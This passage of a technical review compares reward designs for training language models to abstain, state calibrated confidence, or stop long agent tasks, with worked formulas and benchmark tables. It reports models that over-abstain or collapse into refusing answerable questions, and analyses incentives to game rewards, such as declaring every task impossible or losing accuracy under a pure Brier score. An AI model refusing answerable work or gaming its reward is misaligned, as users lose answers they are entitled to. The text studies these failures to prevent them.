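The formula in *TIAR* sets the same 50% confidence threshold for every question as the fixed reward does, although the paper presents it as a correction to the fixed reward. An attempt is worth 2p̂ − 1 on average, so abstaining is better by 1 − 2p̂ with a fixed reward of 0 and by 2(1 − 2p̂) with the new reward. Both differences are zero at p̂ = 0.5, so the formula doubles the incentive to abstain below that confidence and to attempt above it, without moving the threshold.

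Using 1 − 2p̂ directly as a reward would also shift the advantages of the other responses, the side effect behind the small loss of accuracy described earlier. The final method therefore calculates advantages from the +1/0/−1 reward as usual and then adds w(1 − 2p̂) to each abstention's advantage, where w sets the strength of the adjustment. With w = 1:

| Group of eight | Abstention's advantage before | After |
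|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | +2.65 | +3.65 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | +0.90 | +1.61 |
| 4 correct, 1 abstention, 3 wrong | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| 7 abstentions, 1 correct | −0.38 | −1.38 |

The adjustment handles a single lucky answer better than KARL does at λ = 1, since it still encourages abstaining when six of seven attempts fail. It also strengthens the push toward abstaining in groups with no correct answers, and Gao and colleagues blame that push for early collapse. When a model has nearly stopped answering, the adjustment instead encourages it to answer, because one correct answer now counts heavily against the seven abstentions in its group.

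The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for 20 steps on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. This benchmark includes questions that can't be answered as asked, for instance because they have a false premise or leave out necessary details. Its main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines (recall) with the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions (precision). Abstention F1 doesn't account for whether the model knows the answer to an answerable question, so it measures over-abstention only indirectly, through low precision.

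For Llama, the adjustment made almost no difference. F1 was higher with the adjusted reward than with the fixed one on 17 of 31 test sets, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 36% of the time. Accuracy was higher on 11 of 24 sets, and averaged 72.6% with the adjusted reward and 72.7% with the fixed one. On math problems with missing information, one of the six sets with detailed results, the adjustment lowered F1 from 78.9 to 77.6.

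Qwen's F1 rose on four of the same six sets but fell from 85.2 to 79.3 on a set of questions with known and unknown answers. Both versions declined every unanswerable question in that set, but the adjusted model also declined more answerable ones, which lowered precision from 74.2% to 65.7%. The percentages fit a set with only 23 unanswerable questions, in which case the adjusted model declined four more answerable questions.

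The abstract of *TIAR* claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the detailed results the method leads outright in one category for Llama and two for Qwen. Each result also comes from a single training run. On a set of questions about changing facts, Llama's accuracy was 54% at w = 0, 37% at w = 0.3, 56% at w = 0.5 and 55% at w = 1. The paper attributes the dip at w = 0.3 to a weight too small to guide training but large enough to destabilize it. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the dip, and if runs vary that much, differences of a point or two are not evidence for the method.

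### Starting generous, then cutting

The payoffs can also change over time instead of from question to question. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) starts with payoffs that favor attempts and reduces them once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this schedule on logic proofs, not on "I don't know" answers.

In their task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a list of facts and rules and decides whether a statement follows from them. If the statement doesn't follow, the honest response is to say so and to list everything that does follow, which a program checks. This attempt earns r if the list is right and 0 if it isn't. The model can instead claim without proof that the statement follows, which is false but always earns b. If attempts succeed with probability p, they have the higher expected reward when

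p · r / b > 1

A wrong-answer penalty creates the same choice between a safe payoff and a risky one. Adding λ to every payoff gives λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then has the higher expected payoff when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than λ/(1+λ).

Training under a harsh ratio can fail even when the model could have learned to meet it, because the model's attempts improve only while it keeps making them, and below the threshold each update makes them rarer. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore train first at a ratio above the threshold, measure the improved success rate, and lower the ratio to its target once p · r / b, calculated with the target payoffs, exceeds 1.

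The table compares this schedule with training at the target payoffs from the start. It gives the share of false statements that the model correctly identified, first at its lowest point after training at the target payoffs began, and then at the end of training.

| Proofs | Training | Runs | Lowest | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels deep | Target payoffs throughout, 160 steps | 4 | 6–48% | 68–85% |
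| Two levels deep | 100 generous steps, then 100 at target | 1 | 89% | 99% |
| Three levels deep | Target payoffs throughout, 160 steps | 3 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Three levels deep | 200 generous steps, then 160 at target | 3 | 67–80% | 78–82% |

On the shorter proofs, the generous phase raised the success rate from 0.77 to 0.87, which raised the ratio p · r / b at the target payoffs from 0.95 to 1.06. On the longer proofs, it raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77 and the ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. The generous phase for the longer proofs rewarded only valid proofs and lists, not the unproved claim.

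A control run supports the idea that improvement matters. Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the generous phase on the shorter proofs but rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward. The success rate stayed at 0.76, and after the cut the share of false statements identified fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The model recovered even though it was below the threshold at the cut, so the rule for when to cut may be stricter than necessary.

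The scheduled models trained for longer in total, so the comparison is not quite even. The three runs on longer proofs also start from the same generously trained model, so they test the second phase three times and the first only once. All the experiments subtract the group mean without dividing by σ.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests how the schedule might apply to abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a penalty for errors and the option of answering "I don't know". The model initially got 70% of its attempts right, enough for answering to at least break even at penalties up to 2.34. With a penalty of about 0.6, it kept answering and its accuracy rose to 79% in both runs. Under their rule, the penalty could then rise to about 3.8, but not to 9.4, where both models trained at that penalty from the start abstained on at least 99% of problems.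 Nobody has yet trained a model while raising the penalty in this way.

### What each method requires

All of these methods need a reference answer or a checking program, and KARL is the most sensitive to grading mistakes. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, it will mark at least one answer correct in about 15% of groups of eight wrong answers, and KARL's rule will then count abstaining as an error. Gao and colleagues found that a language-model grader that sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining encouraged ambiguous responses, which could pass as either an answer or an admission of doubt. They now detect abstentions by matching set phrases before grading the rest.

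| | KARL | TIAR | Generous, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Any correct answer in the group | Share of attempts that are correct | Success rate on fresh questions |
| Effect of group size | Moves the point where abstaining stops paying | Sets how precise p̂ is | Only its usual role in GRPO |
| Change of stage | Halfway, on a fixed schedule | None | When the success rate passes the target break-even |

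KARL and TIAR both need a model that already abstains in some of its samples. TIAR's estimate is also crude when most samples are abstentions, because with a single attempt p̂ can only be 0 or 1. The schedule doesn't need an estimate for each question, but it requires separate testing during training. Bottman and Oblomkov sampled eight responses to each of 2,000 fresh problems to measure the starting success rate on proofs.

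The methods also differ in whether the developer can choose the wrong-answer penalty λ. KARL's rule has no equivalent setting because the sizes of its rewards cancel. TIAR's derivation extends to any λ if the abstention reward is set to λ(1 − p̂) − p̂, which is zero at the usual break-even confidence, but the published experiments use only λ = 1. Of the three, only the generous-then-cut schedule starts from a target payoff chosen by the developer.

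## Training confidence reports instead of abstention

All of the methods so far let the model abstain during training, so training can reinforce abstention too strongly. An alternative is to require the model to answer every question and state the probability that its answer is right. Software then decides whether to show the user the answer or "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses λ points, the software shows only answers with a stated confidence above λ/(1+λ). A developer can later adjust for a different penalty by moving the threshold, without retraining the model.

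### The Brier score

For this to work, training has to reward the model for stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does this. If *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

(c − a)²

and lower is better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its expected score is 0.7 · (1 − c)² + 0.3 · c², which gives:

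| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The honest report has the best score. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score equals

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the total is lowest at c = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Requiring an answer also keeps the model from getting stuck in near-total abstention, because every response includes an answer to grade. A model that reports 0% on the question above can lower its expected score from 0.70 to 0.57 by reporting 10%. The pull toward the true value is proportional to p − c, so it is strongest when the report is furthest from that value.

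Che and colleagues tested this explanation in simulation by making the Brier score constant below the deployment threshold, which removed the training signal there. The learned confidence fell to the threshold, and the deployed system performed no better, and often worse, than one trained with the full score.

The deployed system can still decline too many questions. A model that is right on 62% of questions might report 62% confidence on every one. Its reports would be accurate on average, but at λ = 2 the threshold is 67%, so users would see no answers, even to questions the model always gets right. To be useful, the reports must also distinguish the questions a model can answer from those it can't.

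Two common metrics measure these properties. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that always reports 62% has a perfect ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

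### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

a − (c − a)²

At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, while either earns 0 at zero confidence. If the model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right.

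The logarithmic score, another standard proper scoring rule, does not work here because its penalty has no upper limit. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, trying to answer and honestly reporting 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would gain by giving up.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL anchor on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. The table compares RLCR with a binary reward, both alone and combined with a second model trained to estimate whether each answer is right.

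| Test | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Binary reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | Untrained | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Six other datasets | Binary reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
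| Six other datasets | Binary reward and second model | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones improved less than the drop in ECE suggests. Reporting 62% confidence on every question would give a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 could come from lowering the average confidence. On the other datasets, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

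The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. When Damani and colleagues asked the binary-reward model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

On mathematics, RLCR and the binary reward produced similar accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%), but RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also reached 0.78 when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, but accuracy on datasets outside mathematics was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can therefore harm a model's abilities even when the examples don't teach it to say "I don't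 know".

These tests measured the confidence reports themselves. They don't establish how many answers a user would see at a given penalty.

### One reward for every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), but they started from the goal of building one model that could serve users with different tolerances for error.

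They first stated a randomly drawn confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1 in each prompt and set the wrong-answer penalty to t/(1−t). The trained model hardly responded to the threshold and declined to answer too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty.

Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. The range of penalties may also have contributed. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so its average over the whole range is infinite. A model that ignored the stated threshold would therefore maximize its expected reward by always abstaining.

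Their second approach calculates the average over thresholds in advance. They rescale the payoffs to +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the break-even confidence at *t*. If the system answers whenever the stated confidence *c* is at least *t*, and all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

2c − c² for a correct answer, and −c² for a wrong one

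This is exactly the RLCR reward, so training with it prepares the model for every threshold at once, without the noise of randomly drawn penalties.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average score if the system shows only answers with at least 50% confidence and loses one point for each error.

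| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy if it answers everything | AUROC | Calibration error | Mean score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training, stated | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| Binary reward, stated | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| Brier-based reward, stated | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | +0.18 |
| Binary reward, from the critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | +0.40 |

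The Brier-based reward turned a loss into a gain without lowering accuracy. PPO's critic, a separate network that PPO already trains to predict the reward, did equally well on this test, and its confidence estimates need no extra training. On AIME 2024 competition problems, which suit the model's ability better, the Brier-based reward raised accuracy from 70.5% to 75.5% and cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.03.

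Wu and colleagues claim that their small model surpasses frontier models at reducing hallucinations. The claim rests on a measure they call SNR gain, which compares the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the same ratio when the system shows everything. It simplifies to

log(average confidence in correct answers / average confidence in wrong answers)

The Brier-trained model scores 0.80, which means its average confidence is about 2.2 times as high for correct answers as for wrong ones. GPT-5 scores 0.21, a ratio of about 1.2. This measure can't detect over-abstention, because halving every confidence report would leave it unchanged, but users would then see almost no answers at λ = 1. GPT-5 still has the higher mean score in the table because it solves many more problems.

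The evidence for transfer to factual questions is also mixed. On SimpleQA, the Brier-trained model's calibration error was 0.46, compared with 0.82 before training and 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. It also still overstated its confidence so much that its mean score at λ = 1 was −0.40, lower than the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

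### Why correctness needs extra weight

A Brier score on its own gives the model a reason to get worse at hard questions. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, and the model reports honestly. Its expected reward is then

1 − p(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to *p*, which Che and colleagues call the accuracy gradient, is

2p − 1

This is negative whenever the chance of success is below one half. A model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.79, but it would earn 0.91 if its success rate fell to 10%, and 1 if it always answered wrongly and reported zero confidence. Hard questions are also the ones that make answering everything score worse than abstaining under a wrong-answer penalty, so a developer who switches to a pure Brier score to avoid abstention collapse could lose accuracy on those questions instead.

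The remedy is to add a reward of α for each correct answer. The expected reward becomes αp + 1 − p(1 − p), and the accuracy gradient becomes

α − 1 + 2p

For any α above 1, this is positive at every success rate. The added term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so an honest report is still best.

RLCR corresponds to α = 1, where the gradient is 2p and vanishes as the success rate approaches zero. If a model has learned to report 0% on a hard question and then answers correctly by luck, RLCR gives it a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so the success is not reinforced. With α = 2, the correct answer would earn 1 point more than the wrong one. Damani and colleagues' accuracy results show little sign of this problem, so a weight of 1 may be enough when a model already solves a fair share of the questions.

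Che and colleagues tested α = 2 on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had produced abstention collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured the model's confidence with a linear probe, a simple function of its internal state, instead of asking the model to state it in words. Across three runs, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter version, coverage ended at 98%, accuracy at 94% and the Brier score at 0.05.

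These results differ greatly from the collapsed runs, but the smaller model still withheld too many answers. Che and colleagues report that the probe started at 47% coverage on questions the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. If the final coverage figure is for the same questions, the system still withheld about a fifth of those answers, which is over-abstention at any penalty below 9. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the probe.

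The summary figures are weak evidence that the models reported higher confidence on questions they answered correctly than on those they got wrong. If accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, the smaller model would score about 0.21 by always reporting 69% confidence, and the larger one would score about 0.06 by always reporting 94%. Both are close to the measured scores.

Their simulations show selectivity more directly. At λ = 4.5, with an informative confidence signal, the best possible policy answers 46.9% of questions. The system trained on confidence reports answered 44.2%, and the one trained with an abstain action answered none.

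### A comparison that favors direct abstention training

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. They trained one RLCR-style model and used the break-even threshold for each penalty to convert its stated confidence into abstentions. They compared the results with those of the five Reinforced Hesitation models described earlier, each evaluated at the penalty it was trained with.

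| λ | RLCR-style: correct / wrong / abstained | Reinforced Hesitation: correct / wrong / abstained | Reinforced Hesitation's lead per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0% | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3% | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2% | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3% | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7% | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4% | +18.6 |

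Reinforced Hesitation did better than RLCR at every penalty above zero. In theory, the two should make the same decisions if they produce the same answers and RLCR's confidence reports are accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that RLCR's task is harder, because the model must estimate confidence accurately across the whole range, whereas a model trained at one penalty only has to learn which side of one threshold each problem falls on.

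Part of the lead comes from inaccurate confidence reports. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% made the RLCR system withhold another 41% of its answers, about 92% of which were correct. That accuracy is above the break-even value for λ = 10, so withholding these answers as a group was over-abstention. Keeping the threshold at 83% would have reduced the lead at λ = 10 from 18.6 points to about 12, and a threshold of 50% would have reduced the lead at λ = 2 from 4.4 points to about 1. A developer could find better thresholds by comparing stated confidence with accuracy on separate problems.

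Reinforced Hesitation used five models and RLCR only one, but that can't explain the whole difference in their scores. The single model trained at λ = 1 also beats RLCR at penalties of 1, 2, 5 and 10, even if RLCR uses the best of the five thresholds for each penalty. At a penalty of 5, for instance, the λ = 1 model scores 56.4 points per 100 problems and RLCR scores 51.9.

However, the starting conditions favored direct abstention training. A model that gets 88.7% of problems right earns a positive score by answering everything as long as the penalty is below about 7.8, so it risks the collapse that Che and colleagues warn of only in the last row. The model trained at λ = 10 still answered about two thirds of the problems, which is evidence that a negative starting score doesn't always lead to collapse. The comparison covers only one dataset and one small model, so it can't establish which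 approach is safer on harder material.

### What stated confidence measures

A threshold on stated confidence is useful only if that confidence reflects the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in eight released models. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no indication that it could later abstain. The model was then shown its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

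Kumaran measured how well the first confidence rating predicted the later choice and correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for the choice was on average 0.16 higher than for correctness. The probabilities the models assigned to their chosen answers showed no such gap. In the four models that answer without a written chain of reasoning, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities.

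If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some cutoff, its confidence will predict whether it abstains very well, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that stated confidence measures anything else. To test whether it does, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the answer probabilities could predict. In the four models without written reasoning, what remained of one type of rating still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This supports the view that the ratings partly express a willingness to commit to the answer.

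The test assumes that answer probabilities capture nearly all of the model's evidence about correctness. This is less plausible for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text. For those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

If the finding holds after calibration training, a threshold on stated confidence could reintroduce the model's own tendency to decline, which the design is meant to bypass. Kumaran did not test models trained with a Brier-based reward. RLCR, which uses such a reward, raised AUROC for correctness from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA, so training can make stated confidence a better predictor of correctness. Repeating the two-step test on an RLCR model would show whether the gap also closes.

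### A separate answer selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train another component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, alongside their reinforcement learning experiments. They had the model generate four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a small add-on to the same model to predict whether each answer was correct. They used 500 separate questions to adjust its predictions, and showed only answers whose estimated probability of being correct was above the threshold.

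They compared this selector with a simpler filter that asks the original model whether its answer is true and adjusts the resulting probability in the same way. The results below are averages at thresholds of 65% and 85%, and use the same score as their reinforcement learning experiments.

| Test | Method | Coverage | Wrong among shown answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
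| TriviaQA | Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Simple filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Learned selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the simple filter and made fewer errors. It scored higher in all three runs, and the 99% interval for its advantage in mean score was 0.010 to 0.026. Refitting the filter with the selector's training labels did not improve the filter, so the labels alone don't explain the gain. The selector also scored higher than the best of the four reinforcement learning setups, which averaged +0.009.

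A system can withhold almost all of its answers even without reinforcement learning. At a threshold of 85%, the simple filter showed only two of its 2,000 TriviaQA answers. The selector, applied to the same answers, showed about 21% of them, and 89% of those were correct. Most of the answers that the selector showed and the filter withheld were therefore correct, and a better estimate of confidence recovered them.

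Training the selector leaves the answering model unchanged, so it can't reduce that model's ability to answer, but it can't improve the answers either. The selector also adds a scoring step for each question. Its main weakness in this experiment was poor transfer. On NQ-Open, which Terven and colleagues did not use to train or adjust the selector, it scored below the 0 that a system would get by declining every question. The second model that Damani and colleagues trained had a similar weakness, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets.

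### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

These experiments can't rank the three approaches because they change several things at once. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on 2,000 questions and their reinforcement learning models on 504. Che and colleagues read abstention from the model's first word but confidence from an added probe, so part of the difference could come from how they measured each one. Mohamadi and colleagues used reward on the validation problems to choose which version of each Reinforced Hesitation model to keep, then compared that version with RLCR on the same problems.

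A fair test would start each method from the same model and use the same questions, grader and total computation, including any supervised preparation. Each method would also have its thresholds adjusted on the same separate set of questions. Otherwise, an RLCR model whose confidence reports were slightly too low would score worse than a model trained at the exact penalty, even if it separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. The final test would use questions not used for those adjustments and include several training runs per method.

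The test should also measure the quality of the answers separately from the decision to show them. Requiring every trained model to answer every question would show whether one had become more capable. Applying each method's decisions to the same set of answers, as Terven and colleagues did for their filters, would show which method was better at choosing which answers to show.

On MATH, answering every question earns a positive total score at most of the penalties tested, so direct abstention training faces little risk of collapse. The most informative experiment would use Che and colleagues' mixture of easy and hard questions, where answering everything loses points. It would train one model using RLCR with verbalized confidence, one using RLCR with extra weight on correctness, and one using a +1/0/−λ reward, then compare how many of the easy questions each still answers.

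## Giving up on long tasks

After each step, an agent that fixes software or operates a computer must choose whether to continue or stop. Each step takes time and money, but it may also show whether the task is going well.

### When continuing pays

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses λ, stopping earns 0 and every further step costs c. If an agent continues for m more steps and then succeeds with probability q, its expected payoff is

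q − (1 − q)λ − mc = q(1 + λ) − λ − mc

Continuing is better than stopping when this is above 0, which requires

q > (λ + mc) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, 20 steps left and a deduction of 0.01 per step, continuing is worthwhile only if q is above 0.6. Without the deduction, the threshold would be the usual 0.5. With the deduction but no penalty for failure, it would be 0.2, so the deduction alone can justify stopping. Steps already taken don't enter the formula, because their deduction is the same whether the agent stops or continues.

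The formula assumes that the agent commits to all 20 steps, but most agents can stop partway. Suppose a coding agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug, so committing to 20 steps is worth −0.2. After five steps it can run a test. Half the time the result raises its chance of success to 90%, and half the time it lowers the chance to 10%. If the agent continues only after a good result, its expected payoff is

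0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 1 − 0.15) − 0.05 = 0.275

Stopping at the start would therefore be premature, even though q was below 0.6.

### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

*Knowing When to Quit* applies a similar rule to mathematical reasoning. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward, r. There is no penalty for using more tokens, so r is also the break-even confidence. At each token, the system estimates the chance that the final answer will be right and stops if the estimate is below r.

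To get these estimates, the researchers had two language models write many full solutions, then trained a small network to predict from a model's internal state at each token whether the final answer would be correct. They did not train the language models further, so the experiments test a stopping rule and not how a penalty changes a model's behavior.

With exact estimates, the rule never scores worse on average than finishing every solution. It can still stop too soon, because it compares stopping only with continuing to the end. Suppose r is 0.5 and the chance of success is 45%, so the rule stops and scores 0.5. If the next few lines would have moved that chance to 90% or zero with equal odds, waiting for those lines before deciding would have scored 0.7 on average. The paper's comparison with rules that wait includes a term for this loss.

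A higher stopping reward makes the system stop more often and makes the answers it finishes more accurate, as a group. (The paper's introduction states the opposite about accuracy, but its results support the claim made here.) In the experiments, the researchers chose the share of attempts to stop and set the threshold to match. The table shows the results when the system stops 90% of attempts on GSM8K's grade-school problems and OlympiadBench's competition problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

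| Model and test | Correct without stopping | Selective accuracy | Correct answers left, as a share of all problems | Stopped attempts that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 87% | 99% | 9.9% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88% | 99% | 9.9% | 87% |
| Phi-3-mini, OlympiadBench | 16% | 64% | 6.4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 43% | 91% | 9.1% | 38% |

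The rule worked better than the alternatives, which decide whether to give up either before the model starts or at one fixed point. On OlympiadBench, the best alternative reached 75% selective accuracy for Qwen and 34% for Phi-3.

But Qwen lost almost four fifths of its correct answers on OlympiadBench. Stopping those attempts as a group is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.6, so the loss may be acceptable. On GSM8K, it would be worthwhile only if λ were above about 6. A fixed stopping rate that suits hard problems can therefore cause extreme over-abstention on easy ones. A developer who knows the payoffs should check that the estimates match actual success rates, then set r from the payoffs and accept the resulting stopping rate.

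### Monitors that stop coding agents

The same problem appears when separate software decides whether an agent should continue. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on finished coding runs to recognize ones that would fail. At step 5 and every third step after that, their monitor reads the agent's three most recent actions and results. They chose its stopping threshold using separate successful runs, aiming to stop at most 5% of them.

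The monitor was evaluated on recordings of complete runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on two sets of real software problems. The recordings show how each run the monitor would have stopped actually ended.

| Test | Runs | Successful runs | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 425 | 306 | 3 | 6 | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 213 | 144 | 40 | 35 | −24.2% |

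On SWE-bench Pro, more than half of the runs that the monitor stopped would have succeeded. It stopped 28% of all runs that would have succeeded, far above the 5% target, so the threshold did not transfer to the harder tasks. Total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%, so the cost per solved task fell. That may suit a company with more tasks than money, but a user whose run was about to succeed gets nothing. A team that tracked only the cost per solved task would not notice the drop in solved tasks.

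Estimating q partway through a run is difficult. At step 5, the monitor separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed with an AUROC of about 0.64. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed from the Start* that an agent's internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. Their method lets a developer choose what share of the runs that would succeed to keep, but a 90% target still allows one in ten of them to be stopped. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, in long research tasks, measures of a model's uncertainty had limited value for predicting failure before the end. These results can all hold because the studies used different signals and tasks, but an agent that quits early will often be acting on weak evidence.

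### Rewards for declaring a task impossible

Some tasks are impossible, for instance because the user asks for a feature that the software doesn't have. A developer may reward the agent for saying that a task is impossible, so giving up can earn reward even without a wrong-answer penalty.

Suppose a fraction f of tasks is impossible, and the agent completes each of the others with probability p when it tries. It scores 1 for completing a task or correctly declaring one impossible, and 0 otherwise. An agent that declares every task impossible scores f on average, and one that attempts every task scores (1 − f)p. With f = 0.3 and p = 0.25, these averages are 0.30 and 0.175, so giving up on every task scores higher. An agent that recognized the impossible tasks and attempted the rest would score 0.475.

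A penalty of λ for failed attempts widens the gap between the two blanket policies if false claims of impossibility still score 0. At λ = 1, always attempting would then earn −0.65. If false claims also lose λ, the ranking of the two policies doesn't change.

Computer-use benchmarks can reward giving up. *WindowsWorld* (2026) gives credit for correctly predicting failure on impossible tasks, and 30 of the 369 tasks in the older OSWorld benchmark are impossible. An agent that declared every OSWorld task impossible would score 8.1%. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) measured a score of 3.0% for Aguvis-7B, a small computer-use model, and 4.9% after they trained it further. An agent that can complete more than about 9% of the possible tasks scores higher by attempting every task than by declaring them all impossible.

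In group-based training such as GRPO, if an agent never completes a hard but possible task, its failed attempts and its false claims of impossibility all score 0. The reward then does nothing to stop the agent from calling this task impossible, a habit it learned on tasks that were.

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trains a model to use one tag for problems that have no solution and another for problems beyond its own ability, since a single "I can't do this" would combine the two claims. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable incurs a penalty. The reward for admitting inability is proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of the model's sampled attempts that succeed and τ is a target set by the developer. If τ is 0.5, admitting inability earns a positive reward when two of eight attempts succeed and a negative one when six do.

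*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents between feasibility, which depends only on the task, and success, which also depends on the agent. Its tests include an "abandon" action for tasks with a missing requirement, and the agent separately reports how feasible it believes the task is.

### Training with unanswerable problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how much such a reward lowers accuracy on solvable problems. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In some runs, they replaced between 1% and 50% of the problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Correct answers to solvable problems and "I don't know" on unanswerable ones earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0, so wrong answers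 carried no penalty.

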